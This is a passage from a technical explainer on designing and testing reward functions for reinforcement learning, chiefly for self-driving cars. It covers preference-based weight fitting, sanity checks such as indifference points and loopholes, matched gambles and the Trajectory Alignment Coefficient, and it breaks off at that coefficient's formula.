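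Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a reward with very little information can lead to better results than an uninformed policy, provided the agent optimises it weakly enough. Developers can weaken optimisation by stopping training early or keeping the policy close to one they already trust, but both methods limit how much the agent can achieve. Marklund and colleagues consider it more promising to let the agent keep learning what people want while it works. Their theorem does not cover this approach, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on regular revisions gives it some support.

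## Setting the weights

A linear reward needs a weight for each outcome it rewards. In a short sketch of good practice, Knox advises designers to be stubborn about keeping the reward linear. The designer first picks the simplest outcome variables that separate degrees of success from failure, and finds a per-step version of each that adds up to its value for the whole trajectory. The designer then combines the per-step versions in a weighted sum and tunes the weights until the reward ranks outcomes, and gambles on outcomes, as the designer would.

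Shi and Knox give reasons for using the linear form, while Knox's sketch gives none. A linear reward is easy to interpret and reuse, and it can turn a hard rule into a penalty with its own weight. It also suits their method of fitting weights, which requires each preference between two drives to divide the possible weights along a flat boundary. With a nonlinear formula, the boundary could have any shape, and the geometry they use would no longer apply.

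Most designers tune weights by trial and error. In a survey that Knox reports, 92% of 24 reinforcement learning experts had designed their latest reward this way. In a related study, experts wrote rewards for a simulated agent that needs both food and water, and 68% of them overfitted the reward to the conditions in which they tested it. One participant tried a reward that led a common algorithm to average 138,092 points, but then chose another that led it to average 1,031.

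Most of the experts (83%) ranked the agent's possible conditions. One expert gave the agent a reward of 1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty and −1 when it was both. This order makes sense for a single moment, but rewards add up over time, so an agent can collect 0.3 at every step by staying beside the water and never eating.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error only for tuning a separate shaping reward, or for correcting the true reward after the agent's behaviour has changed the designer's view of what the task requires. Otherwise, the weights should be based on what people want, which a designer can find out without training a policy.

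### Money as a common unit

If all attributes are in dollars, the designer can add them up without weights. Knox and colleagues suggest a reward equal to the expected change in net profit for everyone a drive affects. Outcomes without a market price would be valued at what people are willing to pay for them. Reinforcement learning researchers already use money as the reward in tasks such as stock trading and tax collection, but Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had done so for driving.

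A surprising number of driving outcomes already have a price. Even the risk of death has one, the value of a statistical life, which government agencies use to weigh safety against cost. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay \$116 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay \$11.6 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is \$11.6 million, which was the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020. A designer should check for a newer one.

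Suppose a faster driving style saves two minutes per trip but adds a one-in-ten-million risk of a death. At \$20 an hour, the time saved is worth about 67 cents. At \$11.6 million per death, the added risk costs \$1.16, so the slower style is better. The two styles would be equally good if the added risk were about one in 17 million.

Prices set the weights, but they don't make the utility linear. On a 10 km route priced at \$2 per kilometre, the car that always stops halfway and the car that cancels half its trips both earn \$10 on average. To distinguish them, the designer has to ask what passengers would pay to be dropped at the halfway point, which may be far less than \$10. The value of a statistical life similarly applies only to small risks, because someone who would pay \$116 to avoid a tiny risk would hardly accept \$11.6 million for certain death.

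Setting the weights also leaves the problem of interaction between attributes unsolved. The two cars with the same arrival rate and the same crash rate still get the same score, whatever weights the designer gives to an arrival and a crash.

Averaging dollars also assumes that people are risk-neutral about money. A guaranteed \$5,000 repair bill counts the same as a 50% chance of a \$10,000 bill, which may suit a taxi company better than a cyclist. Because rich people can pay more to save a minute, a reward based on individual willingness to pay would favour a wealthy passenger over a poorer pedestrian waiting to cross. A designer can avoid this by using one price for everyone, but that choice is a judgement about fairness, which can't be derived from market prices.

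### Narrowing the weights with questions

Shi and Knox turn each choice that a person makes between two trajectories into a linear inequality. They measure attributes so that more is better. If the person prefers the first trajectory and $\Delta x$ lists the differences between the two, the weights must satisfy

$$w\cdot\Delta x\ge0$$

The weights that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Each answer therefore rules out some of the possible weights, and those that remain are consistent with every answer so far. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any preference, so only their proportions matter.

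With two attributes, the procedure is almost the same as a guessing game in which each question halves the range. Suppose the attributes are minutes saved and hard brakes avoided, and scale the weights so that $w_1+w_2=1$. A passenger whose true weights are 0.3 and 0.7 would answer as follows:

| Trade offered | Answer | Range left for $w_1$ |
|---|---|---:|
| None yet | | 0 to 1 |
| Save 1 minute, brake hard 1 more time | Refuse | 0 to 0.5 |
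| Save 3 minutes, brake hard 1 more time | Accept | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Save 5 minutes, brake hard 3 more times | Refuse | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| Save 11 minutes, brake hard 5 more times | Refuse | 0.25 to 0.3125 |

After four answers, the designer knows that avoiding a hard brake is worth between 2.2 and 3 minutes to this passenger. Ten answers would narrow the range for $w_1$ to a width of less than 0.001.

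With more attributes, the region has many sides, and the program has to decide where to cut. One algorithm that Shi and Knox recommend finds the region's analytic centre, the point at which the product of the distances to all the sides is largest. It then asks about a trade to which a person with exactly those weights would be indifferent. Whatever the answer, it removes a substantial part of the region. The number of questions grows as

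$$O(n\log\kappa),\qquad \kappa=\frac{nR}{\epsilon}$$

where $n$ is the number of attributes, $R$ is the size of the starting region and $\epsilon$ is the error the designer will tolerate. Doubling the number of attributes roughly doubles the number of questions, while a tenfold gain in precision adds only a fixed number for each attribute. The bound leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't tell the designer how many questions to plan for. A second algorithm, which uses a centre based on volume, has the same bound but removes more of the region per question. Shi and Knox prefer it when answers are very expensive.

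The program makes up pairs of trajectories with exactly the differences it needs, so nobody has to drive them. It can also round the numbers to make them easier to compare. In the example, it could replace the last trade with two minutes for one hard brake. That would split the range at one third, which is still inside it.

The method treats every answer as exact, so its bound is guaranteed only if the passenger makes no mistakes. If the passenger carelessly accepts five minutes for three hard brakes, the range becomes 0.375 to 0.5, which excludes the true value of 0.3. If every later answer is correct, the range then narrows toward 0.375, and nothing alerts the designer to the mistake. Shi and Knox present no experiments, so the method remains untested with real passengers.

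### Features and imagined trajectories from language models

Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method from 2026, also fits weights to choices between made-up trajectories, but a language model writes the attributes. One copy of the model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what the task should achieve, drop the objectives that can't be measured with the available data, and turn each of the rest into a short program that calculates an attribute. The model also estimates the range of each attribute's total over a whole run.

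An imagined trajectory is a list of totals drawn at random from these ranges. In EARS, the two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two attributes, which is meant to make them easier to judge. The program looks for pairs that different sets of weights would rank differently, even though each set fits the answers so far.

There are two ways to learn from the answers. If they are exact, a standard optimisation program finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities. If they are noisy, EARS assumes that a person chooses the first trajectory with probability

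$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the scores of the two trajectories. This is the Bradley–Terry model. A person whose scores are far apart almost always picks the better trajectory, and one whose scores are equal picks at random. EARS then fits the weights that make the observed answers most likely.

The developers tested EARS in three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling a fleet of cars on a motorway. Each task had two "true" rewards, taken from earlier research and hidden from EARS. EARS received either 1,000 exact or 2,000 noisy preferences between trajectories, all generated from the true reward. In other tests, a language model chose between the trajectories instead, based on a description of the true reward.

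The main alternative was to ask a language model to write the whole reward. It worked from the task alone, from a description that a careful person might give, or from a detailed one based on the true reward's code. The developers compared the results using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, which is 1 when two rewards rank a set of trajectories identically. For four of the six true rewards, the average scores were:

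| True reward | EARS, 2,000 noisy preferences | EARS, language model chooses | Language model writes the reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pandemic: critical cases, strictness and rule changes | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Insulin: health risk | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Insulin: cost and risk of death | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Traffic: average speed | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The last two columns use the description a careful person might give. EARS helped most where direct prompting did badly, and made little difference for average speed, which is easy to describe. A fifth reward added a penalty for tightening lockdown rules when infections were low. EARS scored 0.73 on it with noisy preferences, while none of the directly written rewards scored above 0.37.

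EARS did fairly well on some nonlinear rewards despite its linear weights. The health-risk reward for insulin raises the logarithm of blood glucose to a power and squares the result's distance from a target. A linear reward can match this if the language model writes an attribute that applies a suitable nonlinear function. Performance depended heavily on the attributes. When the developers replaced them with the simulator's raw variables, the score on this reward fell from 0.74 to 0.44, and the score on the cost reward fell from 0.71 to 0.07.

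EARS did worst on the sixth reward, which combines speed, following distance and smooth driving. A collision makes the reward for that step zero, and some penalties apply only beyond a threshold. When a language model chose between the trajectories using the ordinary description, EARS scored about zero and the directly written reward scored 0.27. With the detailed description, EARS scored 0.20, with a standard error just as large. The experiments don't show whether the attributes, the language model's choices or the linear form caused the failure.

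These results are weak evidence about people whose utility is nonlinear in the totals. All six true rewards are sums over time steps, so a linear reward could reproduce each of them with the right attributes. The generated preferences came from a stand-in function that the developers fitted to match the true reward's ranking. This function received only the totals of the attributes in EARS, so the preferences could not reflect anything those totals leave out.

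The developers also compared EARS with two methods that learn from real trajectories, taken from policies at various stages of training on the true reward. EARS needed far fewer preferences than one of them and did at least as well as the other in most cases. Using imagined trajectories therefore did little harm when an automatic judge supplied the preferences. People may find them harder to judge, because drawing each total separately can produce a 30 km trip that takes four minutes. No people took part in the experiments, and the developers leave open whether stakeholders can reason sensibly about such trips.

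### The same trade from two starting points

Both methods assume that only the difference between two trajectories matters. To see what happens when this is false, consider a van that delivers tabletops and sets of legs to a shop that sells tables. The shop can sell only complete tables, so its utility is the smaller of the two totals:

$$u(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,x_2)$$

Suppose the shop is offered two more tabletops in exchange for one set of legs, a trade of $(+2,-1)$. If the van was going to bring one tabletop and five sets of legs, the trade changes the load from $(1,5)$ to $(3,4)$, and the shop accepts because it can sell three tables instead of one. If the load was $(5,3)$, the trade changes it to $(7,2)$, and the shop refuses because it could sell only two tables instead of three.

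The trade changes a linear score by $2w_1-w_2$ from any starting point. A linear user therefore accepts both offers if this change is positive, refuses both if it is negative, and is indifferent to both if it is zero. The shop answered the two offers differently, so no weights fit its answers.

Shi and Knox's method would never reveal this. Suppose the program presents a trade that some of the remaining weights imply the person will accept and others imply the person will refuse. Either answer rules out some of these weights but not all of them, and the program can divide the rest in the same way. The answers therefore never contradict one another, even if the person decides each by flipping a coin.

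Once the shop has accepted $(+2,-1)$, every remaining set of weights implies that it would accept the same trade again. A question about the load of five tabletops and three sets of legs wouldn't rule out any of those weights, so the program doesn't ask it. Shi and Knox count it as a benefit that their method never has to "ask the same (preference) question twice". This saves effort for a linear user, but in the shop's case it leaves out the only kind of question that could expose the error.

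The fitted weights then depend on which loads the program happens to use in its questions:

| Starting load | Trades offered | Answers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tabletop, 5 sets of legs | $(+1,-1)$, then $(+1,-3)$ | Accept, accept | A tabletop is worth at least 3 sets of legs |
| 5 tabletops, 3 sets of legs | $(+1,-1)$, then $(+3,-1)$ | Refuse, refuse | A set of legs is worth at least 3 tabletops |

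Neither pair of answers contains a contradiction. But if the van has room for ten items, maximizing the score with the weights from the top row means loading ten tabletops, and with those from the bottom row, ten sets of legs. Either way the shop gets no tables, whereas five tabletops and five sets of legs would have made five. Equal weights would be no better, since they give every full load the same score.

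EARS has the same blind spot when it treats answers as exact, because it too looks for pairs that divide the remaining weights. When it treats them as noisy, it can accommodate a contradiction. Suppose the shop accepts $(+2,-1)$ once and refuses it once. If $d=2w_1-w_2$, the probability of these two answers under the Bradley–Terry model is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}$$

which is largest at $d=0$. Taken alone, the two answers therefore lead to the conclusion that a set of legs is worth exactly two tabletops and that the shop is choosing at random. In fact the shop has clear preferences both times.

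Restricting each pair to two attributes hides another kind of interaction. EARS sets all the other attributes to zero when it builds a pair, so every question about time and hard brakes describes a trip with, for example, no near misses with cyclists. A passenger who minds hard braking more after a near miss can't express that in their answers.

A designer can check for these problems by offering the same trade from two starting points that are far apart but realistic. The trade should be close to the person's apparent exchange rate, because people give the same answer to an obviously good or bad trade from any starting point. Suppose the passenger whose annoyance is the square of the number of hard brakes values each minute saved as much as avoiding one unit of annoyance. This passenger would accept an extra hard brake to save four minutes on an otherwise smooth trip, where it adds 1 unit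 of annoyance, but not on a trip that already has five hard brakes, where it adds 11. The passenger would accept it on either trip to save 20 minutes, so the designer would learn nothing about the curve from that offer.

People also change their minds, so the designer should repeat a few questions exactly, with the same trade and starting point. If people reverse themselves on these repeats about as often as they do when the starting point changes, the reversals are probably noise. If they reverse far more often when the starting point changes, the designer should look for a missing curve or combination, such as the number of complete tables, because changing the weights or asking more questions of the usual kind won't fix the problem.

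These checks take few questions when the list of attributes is short. Eight attributes make 28 pairs, so testing every pair from two starting points takes 56 questions, before any repeats or changes to a third attribute. A designer with less time can test only the pairs most likely to interact. If a test shows that a curve is nearly straight over the range of trips the car will make, the questions used to fit the weights should come from that range. With Shi and Knox's method, the designer can shift the made-up trajectories towards it.

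Someone can pass the test without being risk-neutral. A person whose utility is $\sqrt{2x_1+x_2}$ accepts the same trades as one whose utility is $2x_1+x_2$, because taking the square root doesn't change which of two guaranteed outcomes is better. But the two people can disagree about gambles, so fitting weights to preferences between guaranteed outcomes covers only part of what Knox asks the reward to match.

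### Judging short clips

So far, each question has been about a complete run of the task. A whole drive takes too long to watch, so many methods ask people about short clips, called segments, and assume that people compare clips only by the total reward in each.

Two clips with the same attribute totals can leave the agent in very different positions. Suppose two ten-second clips each show a car covering 200 metres without braking hard. The first ends with the car in the lane for its exit, five minutes from its destination. The second ends with the car stuck in the far lane, so it will miss the exit and need 13 minutes. A viewer who notices this will prefer the first clip, but no weights can explain the preference because the clips' attribute totals are identical.

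The error is more serious when the totals differ. If the car in the far lane covered 220 metres, the viewer would still prefer the other clip. Comparing only the clips might then suggest that the viewer dislikes progress. If lane position is an attribute, the method could give it its own positive weight, and a car trained on the result might stay in the exit lane long before it needs to. Marklund and colleagues found this confusion of means with ends in rewards learned from clips.

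One remedy is to model the viewer's choice with the bootstrapped return, which adds an estimate of what will follow the clip. For a segment $\sigma$ that ends in state $s'$, it is

$$B(\sigma)=\sum_{t\in\sigma}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the return that the viewer expects from $s'$ onwards. If the reward is −1 per minute, the clips have the same sum, but $V(s')$ is −5 for the car in the exit lane and −13 for the other. The viewer's preference now follows from a dislike of long trips, and lane position needs no weight.

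The bootstrapped return is compatible with linear weights. Let $\Phi_i(\sigma)$ be the total of attribute $i$ within the clip and $\psi_i(s')$ the further amount that the viewer expects before the drive ends. Then

$$B(\sigma)=\sum_i w_i\,\big(\Phi_i(\sigma)+\psi_i(s')\big)$$

Each answer still gives a linear inequality in the weights, but $\psi_i(s')$ depends on what the viewer believes about the rest of the drive. Someone who knows of another exit a minute further on may not mind the far lane. If the designer assumes an eight-minute detour, it will look as if this viewer doesn't care about time.

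The designer can reduce the guesswork by showing the expected arrival time beside each clip, or by replacing clips with summaries of whole drives, as Shi and Knox do. A summary still needs to include anything that matters after the drive. For example, two taxis can finish identical trips with their batteries at 80% and 5%. If the summaries leave out the charge, the operator who must send one of them to recharge can't express a preference between the trips.

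## Testing a reward with single comparisons and gambles

A designer who has chosen attributes and fitted weights can look for mistakes before training a policy. The designer describes a few drives, calculates the return of each by hand, and checks whether the returns rank the drives as people would. Knox and colleagues developed eight "sanity checks" for this purpose and applied them to published driving rewards.

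### Eight checks and a survey

| Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A term rewards a way of driving, and nobody has shown that it leaves the best policies unchanged |
| Preference order | People agree that one drive is better than another, but it has the lower return |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores higher than staying parked at a crash rate people would not accept |
| Loopholes | Undesirable behaviour raises the return |
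| Missing attributes | No term measures an outcome that people care about |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until an algorithm performed well |
| Incomplete description | The designer has not stated the full reward, the discount factor, the time step or the conditions that end a run |

Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward is faulty. Failing any of the last four is only a warning.

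The checks need only the reward formula and a description of the task, although loopholes are easier to find if you can watch a trained policy. Published descriptions are often incomplete. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely, and only one thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions. They had to write to the researchers behind the other nine.

They chose these ten arbitrarily from a survey of 19 papers. The survey includes every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they found at leading robotics and machine learning venues. The papers were published between 2017 and 2020, so the survey's counts describe rewards that are now several years old.

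To check for unsafe shaping, a designer first marks every term that rewards a way of driving instead of a result. Each marked term must then either use a known safe method, such as potential-based shaping, or come with a convincing argument that it does no harm. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards contained shaping and thought that two more arguably did. One of those two encourages the car to keep to the right-hand lane, which is legally required in some US states but not in others.

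Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers studied closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping changed which policies were best, and only three reported the return of their trained policies. Without the return, a reader can't tell whether a car crashes often because it was poorly trained or because the reward made crashing worthwhile.

### Preference order

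In his slides, Knox calls a mismatch in preference order the most powerful method he knows for finding a fault. If $\tau_A\succ\tau_B$ means that people consider drive $\tau_A$ better than drive $\tau_B$, the return should satisfy

$$\tau_A\succ\tau_B\iff G(\tau_A)>G(\tau_B)$$

A single pair of drives that breaks this rule proves that the reward is faulty. The pair doesn't measure how serious the fault is, but a strong preference for the drive with the lower return suggests that the fault is serious. The most useful pairs are therefore those where everyone affected would agree which drive is better.

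In Knox's simplest example, a car earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 point when it crashes on the fifth. Its return is 3, while a car that stays parked gets 0.

Knox and colleagues made the same comparison for the published rewards. One car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and the other stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison (in the tenth task, a collision appears to be impossible), and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. The two that passed were the reward in *LeTS-Drive* and one that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing intersections. The returns for five of the nine are:

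| Reward | Crash halfway | Staying parked |
|---|---:|---:|
| *CARLA* | 501 | 0 |
| Min, Kim and Huh | 674 | 0 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 |
| *LeTS-Drive* | −2,342 | −120 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 |

Knox and colleagues had to make assumptions to calculate these returns, and a designer should check whether the order of the returns depends on them. In *CARLA*, the crashing car earns 500 points for 500 metres of progress and 3 for reaching 60 km/h, and loses 2 for leaving its lane. Knox and colleagues assumed that the damage reading never exceeds 1, which is doubtful, but it would have to exceed 25 million to rank the crash below the parked car. For Min's reward they assumed 30 time steps per second, but any step shorter than about 2.8 seconds gives the same order.

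For *LeTS-Drive*, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71, which the formula gives if the car hits something at zero speed. The table instead uses the average speed they say they assumed, and the corrected value agrees with their later results.

Trip length also matters, because a longer drive earns more reward for progress before the crash while the collision penalty stays the same. A designer should therefore repeat the comparison for the longest trip the car will make.

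*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) gives another pair to compare, in which a fixed obstacle blocks a car's path and the car either waits or drives into it. A human driver would wait, but a car that loses points for every second of delay may get a higher return by hitting the obstacle. One reward in the survey, from a 2019 study of a roundabout, subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision, which also ends the run. Under this reward, hitting the obstacle immediately gives a higher return than waiting for more than ten seconds.

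Abouelazm and colleagues write that new weights may reduce the problem but can't fully solve it. This is true if the wait can last forever, because the points lost by waiting eventually exceed any fixed collision penalty. But a run in the roundabout study lasts at most 50 seconds, so waiting loses at most 50 points and a collision penalty above 50 would be enough. Their own reward has no penalty for running out of time and adds penalties for driving dangerously close to other vehicles. At intersections without traffic lights, the complete reward reduced collisions by 21% on average compared with baseline rewards.

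### Indifference points

A reward can put success above staying parked, and staying parked above a crash, but still accept far too many crashes. Knox gives these three results returns of 10, 0 and −50. If a car succeeds on 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest, its expected return is

$$0.9\times10+0.1\times(-50)=4$$

This is higher than the parked car's 0, although few people would ride in a car that crashes on one trip in ten.

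The indifference point is the success probability $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

With Knox's returns, $0=10p-50(1-p)$, so $p=5/6$. There are then five successful trips for each crash. Knox and colleagues assume that a crash happens halfway, so for trips of length $L$ they convert the result to a distance as follows:

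$$\text{km per collision}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\right)L$$

For 10 km trips, the reward favours driving over staying parked for any car that averages more than $(5+0.5)\times10=55$ km between collisions.

A designer can also work backwards from an acceptable crash rate. Suppose people want at least 100,000 km per collision, which is 10,000 trip lengths. The formula then gives 9,999.5 successful trips for each crash. Those trips earn 99,995 points, so the crash must have a return of −99,995 instead of −50. If the crashing car has already earned 5 points for driving halfway, the penalty has to be 100,000.

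The same method works for other choices between a safe default and a risk. In a video game, for example, a player might have to choose between finishing a level now and staying to collect more points, at the risk of dying when time runs out.

The seven driving rewards that put the crash above the parked car have no indifference point. Under these rewards, even a car that crashes on every trip scores higher than one that never moves. For the other two, rearranging the equation gives

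$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{G_{\text{parked}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{parked}}}$$

With Isele's reward, a successful crossing has a return of 0.8, so this ratio is $9.1/1.8\approx5.06$. A crossing is about 20 metres long, which makes the indifference point 0.11 km per collision. For *LeTS-Drive* it is 1.02 km.

The time limit affects these results. Isele's parked car loses 1 point because it waits until the 20-second limit. The same study used a 60-second limit for intersections with a blocked view. A parked car would lose 3 points there, and the indifference point would fall to about 50 metres per collision if everything else stayed the same. A designer who extends the time limit may not realise that driving can then score better than waiting even with more frequent crashes.

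Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported collisions in the United States, where drivers aged 16 and 17 have the most collisions per kilometre of any age group. They multiplied that group's rate by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of the same age. *LeTS-Drive* has the strictest of the nine rewards, but even under that reward, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers would score higher by driving than by parking.

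This comparison implies roughly 2,000 km per collision for the drunk teenagers and 75,000 km for sober ones. US society permits 16-year-olds to drive but forbids drunk driving, so Knox and colleagues treat the two rates as very rough bounds on the risk it accepts. The comparison is imperfect because police reports miss many minor collisions and because each *LeTS-Drive* map covers a single intersection or curve, where collisions are probably more frequent per kilometre than on open roads. These differences seem too small to account for a factor of 2,000.

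Kilometres per collision also counts a scratched bumper the same as a fatal crash. A designer can repeat the calculation for fatal crashes, using a much longer acceptable distance per crash.

Some researchers may object that a very large penalty will teach an inexperienced car to stay parked. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty in the true reward should not depend on the car's skill, because the true reward is part of the definition of the task. They therefore prefer to start with a competent policy or temporarily lower the penalty. They did not test this advice, and list a demonstration as future work.

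Training software can also undo a large penalty. Knox warns about clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range. Suppose the range is −1 to 1 and the car receives its whole reward at the end of the trip. Clipping then changes the reward for success from 10 to 1 and the reward for a crash from −99,995 to −1, so the indifference point falls from 100,000 km to 15 km.

### Loopholes and the list of attributes

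A loophole lets the agent raise its return through behaviour that its designers would consider worse. For example, a car may drive in circles to keep collecting a reward for progress. Knox and colleagues suggest testing for a suspected loophole by calculating the return of a drive twice, once as it happened and once with the smallest change that removes the bad behaviour. If the original drive has the higher return, there is probably a loophole. They found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already removed them by trial and error.

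In their 2024 review of driving rewards, Abouelazm and colleagues object that checking by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour is impractical in a task as complex as driving, but they found no framework for validating rewards other than the eight checks. They suggest automating the work, starting with programs that generate dangerous traffic situations.

Missing attributes are easier to find, because a designer can compare the formula with a list of outcomes. The review cites nine papers whose rewards have no term for comfort, and finds that driving rewards consistently omit economic outcomes such as fuel use. If too many outcomes are missing to add them all, a designer could penalise the car's overall effect on its surroundings, as Amodei and colleagues proposed. Knox and colleagues warn that this penalty can cause some of the same problems as shaping.

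A designer can find redundant attributes by changing one outcome in an imagined drive and seeing which reward terms change. For example, if a collision penalty and a repair bill both include damage to the car, changing the damage changes both.

### Matched gambles

When a reward scores a crash higher than staying parked, a heavier collision penalty can correct the order. The matched-gamble test can reveal faults that no change of weights can correct. The designer constructs two gambles with the same expected total for every attribute in the reward, and asks the people affected which they prefer. The two gambles have the same expected reward whatever the weights, so if someone clearly prefers one, the designer has to change the attributes or the formula to match that person's preferences.

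Decision analysts have long used tests of this kind. In one experiment, von Winterfeldt studied four models of risky choice, including additive and multiplicative utilities, and formulated independence conditions that could test them.

Suppose a taxi's reward has three attributes: minutes late, hard brakes and minutes spent standing still. These questions test for curvature, interaction and timing, with everything else about the trips held equal:

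| Test | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 10 minutes late on every trip | On time or 20 minutes late, equally often |
| Interaction | On time with no hard brakes, or 20 minutes late with six, equally often | On time with six hard brakes, or 20 minutes late with none, equally often |
| Timing | Standing still for ten minutes in one stretch | Standing still for half a minute at each of twenty gentle stops |

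Both options in the curvature test have an average delay of 10 minutes. A passenger who prefers option A minds a long delay more than twice as much as a delay half as long. A passenger with a train to catch may prefer option B, because a 10-minute delay is already enough to miss it. In either case, a fixed weight on lateness is wrong, and the designer should try a curved function.

The designer can measure the error by asking what guaranteed delay would be as bad as option B. If the answer is 13 minutes, a linear reward underestimates how bad option B is by the equivalent of 3 minutes. If the answer is 10.2 minutes, replacing the linear reward with a curve may not be worth the trouble.

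Some passengers may choose option A only because they like certainty. To check this, the designer can replace option A with an even chance of being 5 or 15 minutes late. The average is still 10 minutes, but both options now involve chance. If a passenger still prefers the option with the smaller spread, liking certainty does not fully explain the preference.

This test can detect risk aversion that the repeated-trade test misses, because repeated trades compare only guaranteed results.

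The interaction test works like the example of the two cars with equal crash and arrival rates, so a clear preference for either option rules out every additive utility. Someone who prefers option A would rather have one trip with both problems and one with neither than two trips with one problem each, while someone who prefers option B would rather keep the problems on separate trips.

Economists call the first preference "correlation aversion." According to *Measuring Multivariate Risk Preferences*, recent theory shows that such preferences influence decisions involving both health and wealth, such as whether to buy health insurance.

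Indifference in this test is weak evidence that the attributes don't interact. *Correlation Neglect in Financial Decision Making* uses investment-choice experiments to study people's tendency to ignore correlation. A passenger who ignores it may notice only that, in both options, half the trips are late and half are rough. The designer should therefore describe each possible trip as a whole instead of listing the chance of a delay and the chance of hard braking separately.

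Testing every pair of attributes takes many questions. *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997) gives a shorter test, which works only if a person's preferences fit a multiplicative utility, a form that allows attributes to interact in a restricted way. Two trade-off judgments are then enough to determine whether the preferences are additive, however many attributes there are. The paper suggests that this can be easier and more reliable than the usual textbook test with gambles.

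For the timing test, the designer can compare two trips with certain outcomes instead of using a gamble. One trip has a single long stop and the other has twenty short ones, but both include ten minutes of standing still, and all their other totals are equal. If a passenger prefers the trip with one long stop, the reward needs another attribute, such as the number of stops or the length of the longest one. The test assumes an undiscounted return.

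Each question should change only one feature. If the options differed in both the spread of delays and the pattern of stops, a preference would still prove that the weights are not the problem, but it wouldn't show what to change.

A designer can't construct a test for a measurement tie from the list of attributes, because the two drives in the tie have the same recorded values. It may help to show passengers a complete log of a trip and ask what else could have happened during the trip that would have changed their opinion of it.

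### Limits of comparisons and gambles

A reward can pass every comparison its designer thinks of but fail one that nobody considered. Isele's reward correctly ranks staying parked above a crash, but a collision every 110 metres is acceptable under it. Designers can find comparisons they would not have imagined by watching a policy act before training it further.

*CriticHack* (2026) uses this approach for rewards that a robot's designers have learned from data. The designers collect one set of runs from the initial policy, score each run with the learned reward, and calculate the average score for successes, for failures in which the robot handles the wrong object, and for all runs. They use these averages to predict whether training on the learned reward will make wrong-object failures more frequent than training on the true reward would.

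The predictions were correct in nine studies, although the researchers made two of them after training. The check took 120 to 512 runs per study, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Somebody still has to decide that handling the wrong object should count as a failure. An initial policy may also perform too poorly to show the failures that a better one would produce.

The results are harder to interpret when the people affected disagree. Suppose half of the passengers prefer option A in the interaction test, and the rest prefer option B just as strongly. The linear reward, which scores the two options equally, is then wrong about every passenger. But the options also tie if the designer adds up the passengers' utilities with equal weights. Averaging the answers would hide the disagreement, so the designer should record each group's answers separately.

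Majority votes can also produce preferences that no reward can match. Suppose passengers rank three driving styles A, B, C, cyclists rank them B, C, A, and residents rank them C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and no set of returns can satisfy all three majorities.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a method for learning a linear reward from preferences that may contain such cycles. The method is meant to respect unanimous preferences, and to follow the majority when its preferences form a consistent ranking. It breaks these two rules less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model. It can't remove a real conflict between groups, so someone still has to decide how much each group's preferences should count.

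People are also poor judges of small probabilities. If each trip is 10 km, one collision per 100,000 km is about one crash in 10,000 trips. Few passengers could say whether they would accept that risk but refuse one in 5,000, yet the first limit implies a collision penalty twice as large as the second. Knox and colleagues avoid this problem by basing their limits on what society permits drivers to do.

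Matched gambles can use even chances instead. According to the independence axiom, a preference between two gambles should stay the same if both become rare and an ordinary trip happens the rest of the time. A designer could therefore ask about an even chance of a crash and apply the answer to a crash that happens once in 10,000 trips. But people's choices often violate this axiom, so the designer should repeat some questions with realistic odds. A preference that disappears when the odds change is weak evidence that the reward needs a new formula.

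## Measuring agreement over many trajectories and trained policies

A single comparison or gamble tests a reward on one case. If people rank a longer list of drives, the designer can measure how closely a reward follows the whole ranking and compare two candidate rewards before training a policy on either. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the measure behind the EARS scores, does this by counting pairs of drives.

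### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues intend the coefficient for projects in which one person knows the task and another writes the reward. The expert ranks a set of trajectories, or compares only some of the pairs. The designer calculates each trajectory's return and checks every pair that the expert compared. A pair is concordant if the trajectory the expert prefers has the higher return, and discordant if it has the lower one. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

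$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

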